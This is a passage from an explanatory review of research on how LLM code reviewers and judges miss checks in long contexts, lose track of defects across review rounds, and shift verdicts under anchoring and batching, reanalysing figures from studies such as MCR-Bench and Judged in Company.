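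The second call has a fresh, short context, so the gain doesn't show that restating evidence would help as much in the original long context. The method also depends on the first call finding the right material. A code reviewer can easily copy out check 3, but not a dangerous query it hasn't found yet.

### Three ways to miss the same fault

If the model doesn't flag a dangerous query in file 30, it might have failed to retrieve check 3 or the relevant code. It might also have retrieved both but reasoned badly, for example by assuming that another function had already made the customer's input safe. Or it might never have compared file 30 with check 3, because it wrote about the other eleven checks and moved on.

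Du and colleagues' experiments mainly separate retrieval from reasoning. They provide little evidence about checks that a reviewer skips, because each prompt ends with one explicit question. A reviewer applying twelve checks to each of forty files has 480 combinations to cover, and its instructions often don't require a verdict on each.

Long contexts may make such omissions more likely by shortening the model's reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), models wrote up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens on average when mathematics problems came with long additional text. Their accuracy on a set of olympiad problems fell by 9% to 15%. If a reviewer also shortens its reasoning, it has less room to go through every check, but the mathematics experiment didn't count omitted checks.

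The web shop's team could investigate by questioning the model in the same conversation. If the model can't quote check 3, retrieval is a likely problem. If it quotes the check but wrongly clears file 30 when asked directly, yet answers correctly in a fresh context, the long context is probably interfering with its reasoning. If it finds the fault as soon as someone asks, it may never have tested file 30 for that fault during the review.

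This diagnosis is imperfect because the question puts the words "check 3" and "file 30" at the end of the context, where they can direct the model's attention to the right passages. The model may then answer correctly even if the check had no influence before the question.

### Does attention cause the omission?

"Attention drift" suggests a cause that people have usually not tested. The term also has another technical meaning in *Attention Drift* (2026), which uses it for a change in the attention of small models that draft several tokens ahead for a larger model to verify. When a reviewer stops applying a check, it is better to call the behaviour an omission and treat attention drift as a hypothesis about the cause.

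Less attention to check 3 in later files would not confirm the hypothesis, because attention and the number of reports could both fall as the context grows without one causing the other. Researchers also disagree about how much attention weights explain. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) recounts the dispute. Jain and Wallace found that changing the weights in text classifiers often barely changed the predictions, and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this didn't rule out that the weights help explain them.

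A convincing test would change the attention directly. Researchers would take a review in which the model misses the query in file 30 and increase only the model's attention to check 3. The model should then report the query without raising more false alarms on safe ones. Increasing attention to an unrelated passage by the same amount should have no effect, and reducing attention to check 3 early in the review should make the model miss violations it would otherwise catch.

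The closest experiment tested 15 moderation models, which classify text as safe or unsafe. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid unsafe passages in neutral encyclopedia text, and the models' average recall fell from 76% at about 250 words to 25% at about 32,000. When they instead filled the whole input with copies of the unsafe passage, recall fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the loss therefore came from the passage's shrinking share of the text, and a smaller part came from length.

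In six of the classifiers, the researchers then increased attention to the unsafe passage in the 5% of heads that responded to it most selectively. Multiplying this attention by two, four and eight raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points, while the same change in randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. This is good evidence that attention contributes to the failure. Removing the surrounding text helped much more, raising recall from 47.8% to 70.2%. Because the attention experiment changed only a small share of the heads, it doesn't show how much of the remaining loss also comes from attention.

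It also tested a different kind of loss, in which classifiers overlooked the material they were judging. The web shop's reviewer seems instead to have stopped applying one of its instructions. A classifier also gives a single verdict, so it has no long series of its own comments competing for attention.

*Beyond Scores* (2026) reports a similar experiment on LLM judges, in which researchers switched off individual attention heads in two models that rate summaries. In one of them, Themis, the heads that noticeably affected the rating were concentrated in two of its 32 layers. Some of these heads pushed towards a wrong rating and others towards the right one. The tests used manipulated summaries, not long reviews.

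*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) is more relevant to reviews with several checks. It compares attention in a Qwen3-14B judge before and after training meant to stop criteria from affecting each other. When the judge analyzed a criterion, the share of its attention on the earlier text of that same analysis rose from 62% to 81% after training. But the comparison covers only ten samples, and training can change much in a model besides attention. Neither study increased attention to a neglected criterion to see whether the judge would apply it again.

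## Do reviewers forget open issues across review rounds?

LLM reviewers lose track of open issues and repeat complaints about faults that developers have already fixed. The evidence that they get worse with every round is weaker, because few pull requests in the best available study went through enough rounds to test this.

In that study, Zheng and colleagues tested seven models on MCR-Bench, a benchmark of multi-round reviews. The seven include GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, and none is among the strongest models of autumn 2026.

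### How MCR-Bench follows a defect

The pull requests come from active open-source projects in Python, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript and C#. In each one, the developer changed the code in response to comments from human reviewers, and the project eventually merged the changes. The researchers left out pull requests later found to have introduced bugs, since the reviewers had evidently missed something. The pull requests averaged 3.8 review rounds, and the longest had ten.

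Each round has its own set of defect cards. A card describes one defect and gives its location, type, severity and state (New, Open, Resolved or Reopened). Half of the pull requests have no more than two defects, so the difficulty rarely comes from the number of issues to remember.

The model gets the current diff and the discussion up to that point, and must list each defect and its state. The discussion is between people, so a model that "forgets" an open defect has overlooked someone else's comment, which is still in its context. A model following up on its own comments might do better or worse.

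An LLM wrote the first version of the cards. Because long histories could confuse it, the researchers had it collect the defects from each round separately, then merge duplicates and assign states. They ran this procedure three times and kept a pull request only if all three runs produced the same defects and states. Two developers then checked the cards independently, and a third helped settle disagreements. The first two agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement).

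These checks make the labels fairly trustworthy, but requiring three identical runs probably removed many of the most confusing histories. MCR-Bench may therefore underestimate how often models lose track of issues.

### Scores from round to round

The table shows F1 for four of the seven models. Another model, GPT-5.2-pro, decided whether each comment matched a defect card.

| Round | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | GLM-4.7 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
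|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.650 | 0.600 | 0.503 | 0.529 |
| 3 | 0.617 | 0.591 | 0.509 | 0.556 |
| 4 | 0.536 | 0.566 | 0.522 | 0.536 |
| 5 | 0.531 | 0.567 | 0.533 | 0.515 |
| 6 | 0.531 | 0.507 | 0.484 | 0.471 |
| 7 | 0.477 | 0.624 | 0.483 | 0.396 |
| 8 | 0.523 | 0.500 | 0.497 | 0.345 |
| 9 | 0.518 | 0.605 | 0.533 | 0.367 |
| 10 | 0.286 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that most models get worse as rounds accumulate. Haiku and DeepSeek fit that pattern, but GLM-4.7 shows little trend before round 10, and GPT-5.2 did about as well in round 9 as in round 2.

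The round-10 scores deserve almost no weight. About 85% of the 2,269 pull requests have three, four or five rounds. Since the average is 3.8 rounds, at most about 220 can have gone beyond round 5, and far fewer can have reached round 10. The seven models' scores for that round are all simple fractions: 1/3 for four of them, and 2/7, 1/2 and 4/9 for the others. A single pull request with three defects could produce all seven scores. F1 is twice the number of correct reports, divided by the number of reports plus the number of real defects, so a model that makes four reports on that pull request, one of them correct, gets 2/7, which is Haiku's score.

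The early rounds are better evidence because about half of the pull requests reach a fourth round. Between rounds 2 and 4, five models' scores fell, mostly by small amounts. Haiku's fell by 0.114 and the other four fell by between 0.03 and 0.05, while GLM's and DeepSeek's improved slightly.

Even that decline may not come from the longer history, because projects have already merged the easy pull requests by round 6, which leaves a different group from round 2. Zheng and colleagues cite figures from projects that use the review system Gerrit, where changes with one round took 0.33 days to review, those with two to six rounds took 5.3 days, and those with more than six took 31.3 days. Some of that time is waiting, but changes that need many rounds are probably harder on average.

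GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7 did not decline along with DeepSeek, so difficulty alone does not explain DeepSeek's decline unless the late pull requests were hard only for some models. A fairer comparison would follow the same pull requests from their first round to their last.

### Lost defects and repeated ones

Suppose the web shop's reviewer finds a dangerous query in file 5. It could make two opposite errors on this query in four rounds:

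| Round | What the developer does | Correct response | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Submits the query | Report it as New | Reports it as New |
| 2 | Changes only other files | List it as Open | Omits it |
| 3 | Repairs the query | Mark it as Resolved | Marks it as Resolved |
| 4 | Renames a button | Leave it out | Reports it as New |

The omission in round 2 is a miss, and the report in round 4 is a false alarm. Both errors are common in MCR-Bench. When four programmers sorted the models' errors by cause, forgetting an unresolved defect was the largest cause of misses, at 25.1%. The models mistook a partial repair for a complete one in another 15.2% of misses, and accepted the developer's claims without checking the code in 6.5%. Most of the remaining misses, such as overlooked connections between files, could also occur in a single-round review.

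Repaired defects that the model raised again as new were the largest group of false alarms, at 32.5%. Another 27.8% were optional suggestions or speculation that the model presented as defects. These percentages are shares of the errors, so they don't show what share of open defects models forget.

A simple preference for recent material would explain the omission in round 2, when the model had newer code to read as well as the comment from round 1. It would not explain the false alarm in round 4, because a reviewer that favoured recent material should go by the repair, which came after the complaint. The fault is no longer in the current code, so the model must have got it from something older, such as the original comment.

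When the models identified the right defect but gave it the wrong state, about 60% of their mistakes were labelling an old defect New. Resolved defects labelled New made up 38.3% of the wrong states, and Open defects labelled New made up 22.1%. A possible explanation is that an old complaint still influences the model, but the information about when someone made it and what happened afterwards does not. Haiku gave the correct state for 80% of the defects it found, GPT-5.2 for 71%, and Qwen3 Max for only 44%.

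In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) tested the effect of outdated material directly, although their model revised code rather than reviewing it. They gave Qwen2.5-14B correct solutions to 27 small programming tasks, five times each, and allowed it to return them unchanged. The model broke 4 of the 135 programs when given a test report on the current code, and 34 when given a failure report from an earlier, faulty version. In one example, a program that encodes text had wrongly shifted letters by 12 places before a repair changed the shift to 4. After receiving the old report, the model changed it back to 12.

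The starting programs were identical, so the report must have caused the difference. A reviewer could make the same kind of mistake by treating an old comment as a description of the current code, though nobody seems to have run this experiment on reviewers.

MCR-Bench provides little evidence about forgotten security faults in particular, because only 0.63% of its defects, or roughly 34, involve security and privacy. Nearly half of its defects are trivial or minor. The models found trivial defects 41% of the time and critical ones 52% of the time, so a count of missed defects somewhat overstates the practical damage.

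### Existing review pipelines did worse

Many teams use a review pipeline, which is software that selects the context and prompts the model in several steps. Zheng and colleagues tested two pipelines with six of the models. PR-Agent analyses the diff and related information about the pull request. Hybrid-Review first runs a program that looks for suspicious code, then passes the program's warnings to the model.

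The pipelines scored below direct prompting in 11 of 12 comparisons, often by a wide margin. GPT-5.2's F1 was 0.542 with direct prompting, 0.310 with PR-Agent and 0.275 with Hybrid-Review. The exception was Qwen3 Max, which scored 0.357 with direct prompting and 0.369 with PR-Agent. But its direct prompting score was 0.153 on C#, compared with about 0.39 to 0.42 on the other languages, and PR-Agent's advantage would disappear if C# were excluded.

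The researchers suggest that the pipelines fail because their designers built them to review a pull request only once. When the pipelines select and process context, they may discard the comments and code changes that show whether an old defect is still open. That is plausible, so the comparison isn't evidence against pipelines designed for several rounds.

PR-Agent found fewer defects than direct prompting, but its comments were often more informative. For GPT-5.2, the informativeness score rose from 0.36 with direct prompting to 0.93 with PR-Agent. A team that compared the two by how useful each comment looked would probably choose PR-Agent and miss more defects.

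### New objections in every round

A reviewer that remembers every old issue can still prolong a review by raising new objections each round. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of work (programs, technical documents and presentation scripts) and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find them. In some conditions the model reviewed the unchanged work a second time, either in a fresh context or with its earlier questions and an author's answers to them. The table gives averages per piece, with both rounds counted together.

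| Review | Planted errors found | False findings | Repeated findings | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 2.64 | 5.23 | 1.43 | 0.376 |
| Second round with questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 3.70 | 0.303 |
| Second round in a fresh context | 3.10 | 9.70 | 5.60 | 0.263 |

The second round found a few more real errors but also reported many more false ones. With questions and answers, it added about nine false findings for every new correct one. Song attributes this to pressure to report something after the easy errors have been found, meaning that a model asked for errors tends to list some whether or not any remain.

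These figures somewhat overstate the drop in precision. Song counted every finding outside the five planted errors as false, even if it pointed to a real weakness, and counted repeated findings against precision. Without repeats, precision falls from about 34% to 26% when the reviewer sees the earlier questions and answers, and to 24% in a fresh context. Seeing the earlier exchange then helps only a little, because much of its benefit came from avoiding repeats.

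The exchange also led reviewers to criticise the author's answers instead of the work. In a pilot test, telling them not to do this reduced false findings only from 11.4 to 10.5 per piece.

Prompts for repeated review can encourage new complaints. One in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a benchmark for code review agents, includes the question "What Bugs Did You Miss?", which assumes that the model missed some. The same prompt also protects against forgetting by telling the model to carry forward all valid issues from its previous review.

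A model that also makes the changes it asks for may never stop revising. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) had two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B, repeatedly look for and fix bugs in short C++ programs without any record of earlier versions. In runs that began with correct programs and allowed one edit at a time, Gemini broke a correct program in 29% of steps and repaired a broken one in only 6%. Some runs ended in a cycle of adding and removing the same changes, and some of these cycles alternated between a correct program and an incorrect one. A model with no history has nothing in its input to show that it asked for the opposite change two rounds earlier.

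*Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system that translates mathematics into machine-checkable code. Its review loop continues only while earlier comments remain unresolved, and it stops after at most five rounds. A revision doesn't trigger a fresh review, which prevents endless new objections but could also let a fault introduced by the last repair go unnoticed.

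A reviewer with no memory of earlier rounds can still repeat an objection. In *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), an AI system revised 30 machine-learning papers over five rounds, with a reviewer that saw only the current version each time. The system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in experiments and presentation but only 2 of 18 concerning the central idea. The reviewer kept objecting to a lack of novelty until the last round because the idea hadn't changed.

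Vats and colleagues checked the 17 novelty objections that remained. Fourteen cited specific earlier work, and all 23 cited papers existed and supported the objections. Persistence alone would not have shown that the objections were valid. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), for example, LLM reviewers had accepted every LLM-written paper by the third round but still rejected 5% of the human-written ones after the sixth, which may reflect a bias against some human writing.

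Other revision loops settle quickly. In *HLER* (2026), a system for economic research, most of the 12 runs stopped after two or three revisions, and the reviewer's average score rose from 4.8 to 6.3 out of 10. But a score can level off while the reviewer still has objections that the author hasn't dealt with. *AstroReview* (2025), which reviews proposals for telescope time, found that authors' systems sometimes made only superficial edits and reviewers then repeated much the same comments. It therefore checks how much the text has changed as well as whether the score has levelled off.

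### Does an explicit record help?

The models in MCR-Bench had the whole discussion in context and still confused old defects with new ones, so giving a reviewer more of the raw history probably won't be enough. With an explicit list of issues and their current states, the model wouldn't have to work out those states again from dozens of comments.

Wang, An and colleagues (2026) built a system called *PaperJury* around such a record. In each round, language models review the current version of a scientific paper. Ordinary software then merges their findings into a list that tracks each issue across rounds, and decides when to stop. On 12 papers, the system's F1 against issues raised by experts was 0.656, compared with 0.519 for a loop in which an LLM judged the issues and decided when to stop. The LLM-run loop reached its limit of five rounds on two papers, while PaperJury never did.

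The record may contribute little to PaperJury's results, because the system also uses several reviewers and a trial in which models argue for and against disputed findings. Wang and colleagues removed five other components one at a time to measure their effects, but they did not test the record this way.

Gao and colleagues tested a related safeguard for code repair. It tied each test report to the version of the code that produced it, accepted only changes that passed further tests, and kept the last good version. In 540 runs with a smaller Qwen model, half with the safeguard and half without, it prevented all observed damage to programs that were correct at the start, but the model repaired fewer faulty programs with it. Because the safeguard had several parts, the results don't show how much linking reports to versions contributed.

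A fairly simple experiment is still missing for code review. The same model would review the same pull requests twice, once with the raw discussion alone and once with an added list of issues, each tied to a version of the code. Researchers would count forgotten defects and repeated ones separately, because a list that helps the reviewer remember open issues could also lead it to raise repaired ones again if nobody updates the list.

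## Do earlier verdicts change later ones?

Earlier verdicts can change later ones, mainly on borderline items, and so can the other items in the same prompt. The best evidence comes from batches of 25 items, where small models changed up to 22% of their decisions when the items were batched differently. It is less clear that reviewers tend to repeat their earlier verdicts, because in the largest study of long conversations the models may have moved away from theirs.

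### Many items in one conversation

Temkit tested twelve models, ranging from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on items shown with and without a history of earlier answers. The models gave 84,088 answers, nearly all in March 2026. They judged whether code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate, or whether a meal was healthy. Each of these three domains had 21 test items, seven clearly good, seven borderline and seven clearly bad.

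Each history held 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions, with answers that were 90% "no", 90% "yes", or evenly split. The answers were all correct and were written into the conversation in advance, not produced by the models themselves. Most models judged each item ten times in each condition.

A model's most common answer after a history differed from its most common answer without one in 15.3% of the comparisons. The rate was about 29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals. Random variation explains some of these changes but probably not most, because models were about 97% consistent across repeats without a history. Temkit suggests that code was affected most because "production-ready" is a vague standard.

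The more a model's answers on an item varied without a history of earlier verdicts, the more adding a history changed them (correlation 0.47). Answers on clearly bad items hardly changed on average. The clearly bad code included SQL injections, so this effect is a poor explanation for a reviewer missing four obvious ones in a row. It could more easily explain a changed verdict on a query that is only dangerous under unusual conditions.

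The average shift did not grow between 5 and 50 earlier questions, and no test used fewer than 5. But in one follow-up experiment that measured the probability of "yes" directly, Llama 3.2 3B's probability rose by another 4 points between 5 and 50 questions when the history was mostly "no", and by another 13 points when it was mostly "yes".

### More lenient or more severe?

The size of Temkit's reported shift towards "no", about five percentage points, depends on an unusual average, and its direction may be wrong.

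The study measures each shift with a bias score. After a history of mostly "no" answers, or an evenly split one, the score is the change in the share of "no" answers. After mostly "yes" answers, it is the change in the share of "yes" answers. A negative score after a "no" history should therefore mean that the model said "no" less often, but the paper describes it as a shift towards "no":

| History | Average bias score | Meaning by the definition | Meaning in Temkit's discussion |
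|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | 11 points more "yes" | 11 points more "no" |
| Evenly split | −0.101 | 10 points more "yes" | 10 points more "no" |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | 5 points more "yes" | 5 points more "yes" |

The headline value, −0.054, is the average of these three scores, so it combines changes in "no" with changes in "yes".

Other results in the paper support the definition. The five examples with the largest shifts, which score −1.00, are comments that GPT-4.1 Nano rejected all ten times without a history and accepted all ten times after mostly "no" answers. When Temkit measured the probability of "yes" for the code items, it rose after both kinds of history, from 13% for GPT-4.1 Nano and 14% for Llama 3.2 3B. Several scores for these two models on the same code are around −0.36. If a negative score meant more "no" answers, the share of "yes" answers would have had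 to fall by 36 points from about 13%, which is impossible.

If the definition is right, seeing earlier judgments made the models more lenient on average, and seeing rejections had the largest effect. That would be a contrast effect, the opposite of anchoring: a mediocre program looks better after a run of bad ones. Temkit has published the answers, so anyone can recount them to settle whether the definition is right. The share of answers that changed is 15.3% whether the models became more lenient or stricter.

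The analysis leaves out answers that were neither a clear "yes" nor a clear "no", which made up about 7% of all answers and 22% of Claude Opus 4.6's. If all of these had gone against the effect, it would almost disappear.

Two further experiments tested which parts of the history matter. In the first, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B judged the code after 50 prewritten factual questions and answers, such as one about the capital of France. Their bias scores were −0.05 and −0.18, compared with −0.30 and −0.45 after 50 evenly split judgments, so earlier judgments had a larger effect than unrelated questions and answers.

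The second experiment put five "biased" turns from the mostly-"no" condition at the start, at the end, or throughout a conversation with 45 evenly split ones. The scores were −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38 respectively, and Temkit concludes that five such turns are enough wherever they appear. But the same two models had averaged about −0.38 on the same code after evenly split judgments alone. The five extra turns may have had no effect, in which case the experiment can't show whether their position matters.

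### Sorted and interleaved items

Temkit also had three small models judge all 21 items of a domain in one conversation, so this time the history consisted of their own answers. One version ordered the items from clearly good to borderline to clearly bad. The other alternated items likely to get a "yes" with items likely to get a "no".

With the sorted items, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% near the beginning to 100% by position 14. The clearly bad items began at about that point, and a reviewer without any memory would have rejected them too, so the rise may not be drift. Temkit acknowledges this confound in an appendix. With the alternating items, the share showed no significant trend across positions, as expected when good and bad items are spread evenly.

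Comparing each item's verdict with its own verdict in a fresh context avoids most of this problem. Verdicts in the sorted conversations differed from those in fresh contexts by an average of −0.015, which is not statistically significant, while verdicts in the alternating conversations differed by −0.116. Opposite shifts early and late in the sorted conversations could cancel out and leave an average near zero. Even so, the results give little support to the paper's advice to alternate expected passes and failures when a team has to judge items together. A better test would place the same item early in some conversations and late in others.

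### A previous score next to the work

A reviewer can also learn of an earlier verdict without a long conversation. Systems that revise a text until it is good enough often attach the last score to the new version. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested the effect of such a note with three versions of a prompt:

- C0 contains the task, the answer and the rubric.
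- C1 adds that the answer is a revision.
- C2 adds that it is a revision, the number of the attempt, and a prior score.

The judges scored 20 fixed answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. GPT-5.2 had been instructed to write answers that were competent but not exceptional. They included summaries, code reviews, creative texts and answers to factual questions. The prompt presented the prior score as a real evaluation, but it was a random number below 4 and contained no information about the answer. Eight models produced 185,271 valid scores.

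The difference between C0 and C1 is the effect of framing the answer as a revision. The difference between C1 and C2 is meant to show the effect of the prior score, but C2 also mentions the attempt number, so the design separates framing from the score only approximately. For one creative text, which the researchers picked because it showed a strong effect, GPT-4.1's average score was 5.00 in C0, 4.80 in C1 and 4.36 in C2. Framing thus lowered the average by 0.20 points, and the prior score and attempt number together lowered it by another 0.44.

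These are the total effects, from C0 to C2, averaged over all 20 answers:

| Judge | Change in score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
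| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to 0.00 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to 0.00 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight intervals lie below zero, two of them only just. Most judges became stricter, but the effect ranged from negligible to large, and model size did not predict it. All eight models were at least a generation old when the study came out in August 2026.

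Scores on the five code-review tasks moved by only 0.05 points on average, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 in the other three categories. This seems to contradict Temkit's finding that code was the most sensitive domain. But the two studies used different questions, and a rubric with defined score bands may leave less room for influence than a yes-or-no question about whether code is ready for production. Five tasks are also too few to say much about code in general.

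GPT-4.1 gave the creative text almost the same score whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9, which Kapetanovic and colleagues take as a sign that the mere presence of the note causes the shift. For one of the summaries, however, each additional point in the prior score raised GPT-4.1's score by about 0.27, or nearly 0.8 points over the same range. No prior score was above 4, so the experiment can't show whether a high earlier score makes a judge too generous.

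The researchers then tried telling the model to disregard earlier scores and, separately, asking it for a step-by-step analysis of that summary. Neither reduced the drop caused by the prior score and its note. GPT-4.1's score fell by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.46 with the warning and 0.63 with the step-by-step request. The warning stopped the score from following the value of the prior, but the model still scored the summary lower whenever the note was present.

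Wrong labels had a similar effect on a practical task, checking marketing messages against a set of rules at Infobip, the communications company where the researchers work. In 222 cases where an older classifier had chosen the wrong label, GPT-4.1 chose the right one 21.6% of the time in C0 and 23.0% in C1. Framing therefore made almost no difference here, but accuracy fell to 11.3% when the model also saw the old label and the rest of the note.

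Kapetanovic and colleagues replaced the classifier's correct labels with false ones for 219 messages, and GPT-4.1's accuracy dropped from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the false label was there. The same kind of instruction appeared to work on labels but failed on a score, so leaving the old verdict out of the prompt is safer than telling the model to ignore it.

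Leaving out an earlier verdict can discard useful information, since a weak first draft makes a weak second draft more likely. A human reviewer who used that fact wouldn't be irrational. But the random scores in this experiment were uninformative, and most of the judges still shifted their own scores.

### Several scores in one answer

Researchers had already suspected anchoring in judges that give several scores at once. In 2024, Stureborg and colleagues attributed the near-perfect correlation between GPT-4's coherence and consistency scores to anchoring. The correlation alone doesn't prove this, because a model might confuse the two qualities even when it scores them in separate calls.

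They therefore also changed the order of the scores. When GPT-3.5 Turbo scored coherence first, its agreement with experts was 0.400 by Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. When it scored coherence second, third or fourth, agreement was 0.391, 0.359 and 0.368. The decline is small and uneven, but the summaries and the quality being scored stayed the same, so it fits the idea that scores already on the page interfere with the next one.

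### Many items in one prompt

Teams often ask for verdicts on many items in a single prompt to avoid paying for the same instructions with every item. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows how this can go wrong, using one student's answer to a question about an organism's range of tolerance. A human grader marked the answer correct, and so did Qwen3-4B when the prompt contained no other answers. When the answer was batched with 24 others, the model called it partially correct in two random batches and correct in a third, each time with a probability of at least 85%.

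A grader is called separable if it gives an item the same verdict in every context. An item's context consists of its slot in the prompt (s), the other items in the batch (N), and the order of those other items (ω). If Yᵢ(c) is the verdict on item i in context c = (s, N, ω), separability requires Yᵢ(c) = Yᵢ(c′) for every item and every pair of contexts. An ordinary LLM doesn't guarantee this, because by the time it writes its twelfth verdict in a batch of 25, it has processed all 25 texts and written eleven verdicts.

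Xie and Alanwar measured how far real models are from separability by sorting the same 2,000 items into different random batches of 25 and counting how many decisions changed. They did this for harmful comments on social media, short answers to science questions, and reviews whose star rating the model had to guess. For the reviews, the decision was whether the rating was at least four stars.

| Models | Task | Decisions that changed | Excess over the largest control |
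|---|---|---|---|
| Five with 4–9 billion parameters | Comments and student answers | 11–22% | 6.5–13.3 points |
| Four with 14–32 billion parameters | Comments and student answers | 6–15% | 4.2–9.1 points |
| Five with 4–9 billion parameters | Star ratings | 2.9–3.9% | 1.4–2.0 points |

Some controls made trivial changes to the same batch, such as new item labels or a reworded instruction. Another ran the same prompts one at a time on the chip. This changed at most 2.1% of the decisions on comments and student answers, so ordinary numerical noise explains little of the effect.

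Star ratings changed so rarely because they are easy to judge. The models' ratings closely matched the real ones, and most of the ratings that changed stayed on the same side of four stars. On the two harder tasks, if a model was unsure of a decision when it judged the item alone, that decision changed between batches 14% to 38% of the time. If it was sure, the decision still changed 6% to 21% of the time.

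All nine models have open weights and are far smaller than the strongest commercial models. The Qwen3 hybrids ran with reasoning turned off. Xie and Alanwar also report an earlier test on Jev 1.13, a commercial decision model. Putting 16 Chinese comments in each request changed 9% to 11% of its decisions, while repeating the same batches changed less than 2%.

### Order, slot and membership

To find out which part of the context matters, Xie and Alanwar changed some parts and kept others fixed. For Qwen3-4B on the student answers, the results were:

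| What changed | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Order and slot | 12.0% |
| Order and membership | 12.2% |
| Order, slot and membership | 13.5% |

We can separate the parts by subtraction. If an item passes in a share p of all random batches, two such batches disagree about it with probability 2p(1 − p). This is twice the variance of the decision, so, like variance, it can be divided among independent random choices. Changing membership as well as order and slot adds 1.5 points to the disagreement rate, and changing slot as well as order and membership adds 1.3. The remaining 10.7 points come from the order of the neighbours and from combinations of slot and membership.

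Across the five smaller models and both harder tasks, the order of items in a batch accounted for 62% to 80% of the changed decisions, and which other items were in the batch accounted for 0% to 14%. Teams may therefore have less reason to worry about an unlucky mix of items, but keeping the same batch together does not keep its verdicts stable if the order changes.

The rest of a batch can affect the verdict on an item in two ways, through the neighbouring items' texts and through the verdicts already written. Xie and Alanwar call these the text channel and the verdict channel. To separate them, they stopped the model just before it wrote its verdict on a chosen item and edited what came before. Replacing only the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of the decisions, and replacing only the neighbours' texts changed 9% to 26%.

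Replacing both changed 9% to 22%, less than the sum of the two separate effects in every case. If the channels worked independently, their effects should roughly add up. They may fall short partly because texts and verdicts from different batches contradict each other, which seems to make the model less certain. The edits may therefore exaggerate how much each channel matters in a normal batch.

Results from unedited batches support the same conclusion. The first item in a prompt gets its verdict before any other verdict exists, so the other items can affect it only through their text. When the researchers reordered the other items, 4.0% of decisions on first items changed, compared with 9.9% to 11.8% at the other positions they tested.

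Jev's decisions changed with the batch, even though it answers for each comment without writing out the other verdicts. This shows that the text of the other comments can be enough by itself to change a decision.

### How small shifts flip many decisions

Hardly any of this showed up in average accuracy. Xie and Alanwar measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen harmful comment above a randomly chosen harmless one, or a correct answer above an incorrect one. When the five smaller models scored items in batches instead of one at a time, their AUROC changed by between −0.033 and +0.010.

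Accuracy can stay the same even when decisions change, because the errors can fall on different items. Suppose a grader marks the same 100 answers twice, grouped into different batches, and gets 20 wrong each time. If 14 of the errors are the same, accuracy is 80% both times, but 12 students get a different decision.

AUROC also doesn't depend on where the line between acceptable and harmful falls. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of the comments when it judged them one at a time and 31% when it judged them in batches, yet its AUROC rose from 0.827 to 0.835. A website that checked only AUROC would have approved the switch to batches and left many more comments online.

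Another reason so many decisions change is that a pass mark can turn a small difference in score into a different verdict. Xie and Alanwar assume that the model makes each decision by comparing a latent score with a threshold. Suppose these scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across many essays, and the pass mark is at the median. If the batch contributes 1% of the variance, its influence has a standard deviation of 1 point, because 1² is 1% of 10².

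An essay's latent scores from two random batches then differ by about 1.13 points on average. If scores are normally distributed, each one-point band near the median contains about 4% of the essays. The pass mark therefore falls between an essay's two scores in about 1.13 × 4%, or 4.5%, of cases.

If the context contributes a share D of the variance and the pass mark is at the median, the fraction of decisions that change is arccos(1 − D)/π, or about √(2D)/π when D is small. This fraction is 14.4% when D is 10% and 4.5% when D is 1%, so reducing D to a tenth reduces the changed decisions only to about a third. D was estimated at 6% to 24% on the two harder tasks. Fewer decisions change when the pass mark is far from the median, because fewer essays score close to it.

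The square root also explains why majority voting has a limited effect. Xie and Alanwar had each batch judged in nine different orders and took the majority verdict. This required nine times as many judgments, yet 52% to 60% of the verdict changes between two sets of batches remained. Voting over different orders can't remove the effect of batch membership, which is small as a share of the variance but larger as a share of the decisions.

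Voting over different batches varies which items are judged together, but after fifteen random batches, the majority verdict still differed from the single-item verdict for 8.4% to 17.8% of items, compared with 10.9% to 19.8% for one batch. Batching therefore had a consistent effect on verdicts, in addition to the variation between batches. Smaller batches helped only a little, as verdicts in batches of five still differed from single-item verdicts 9% to 16% of the time.

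### The case for batching

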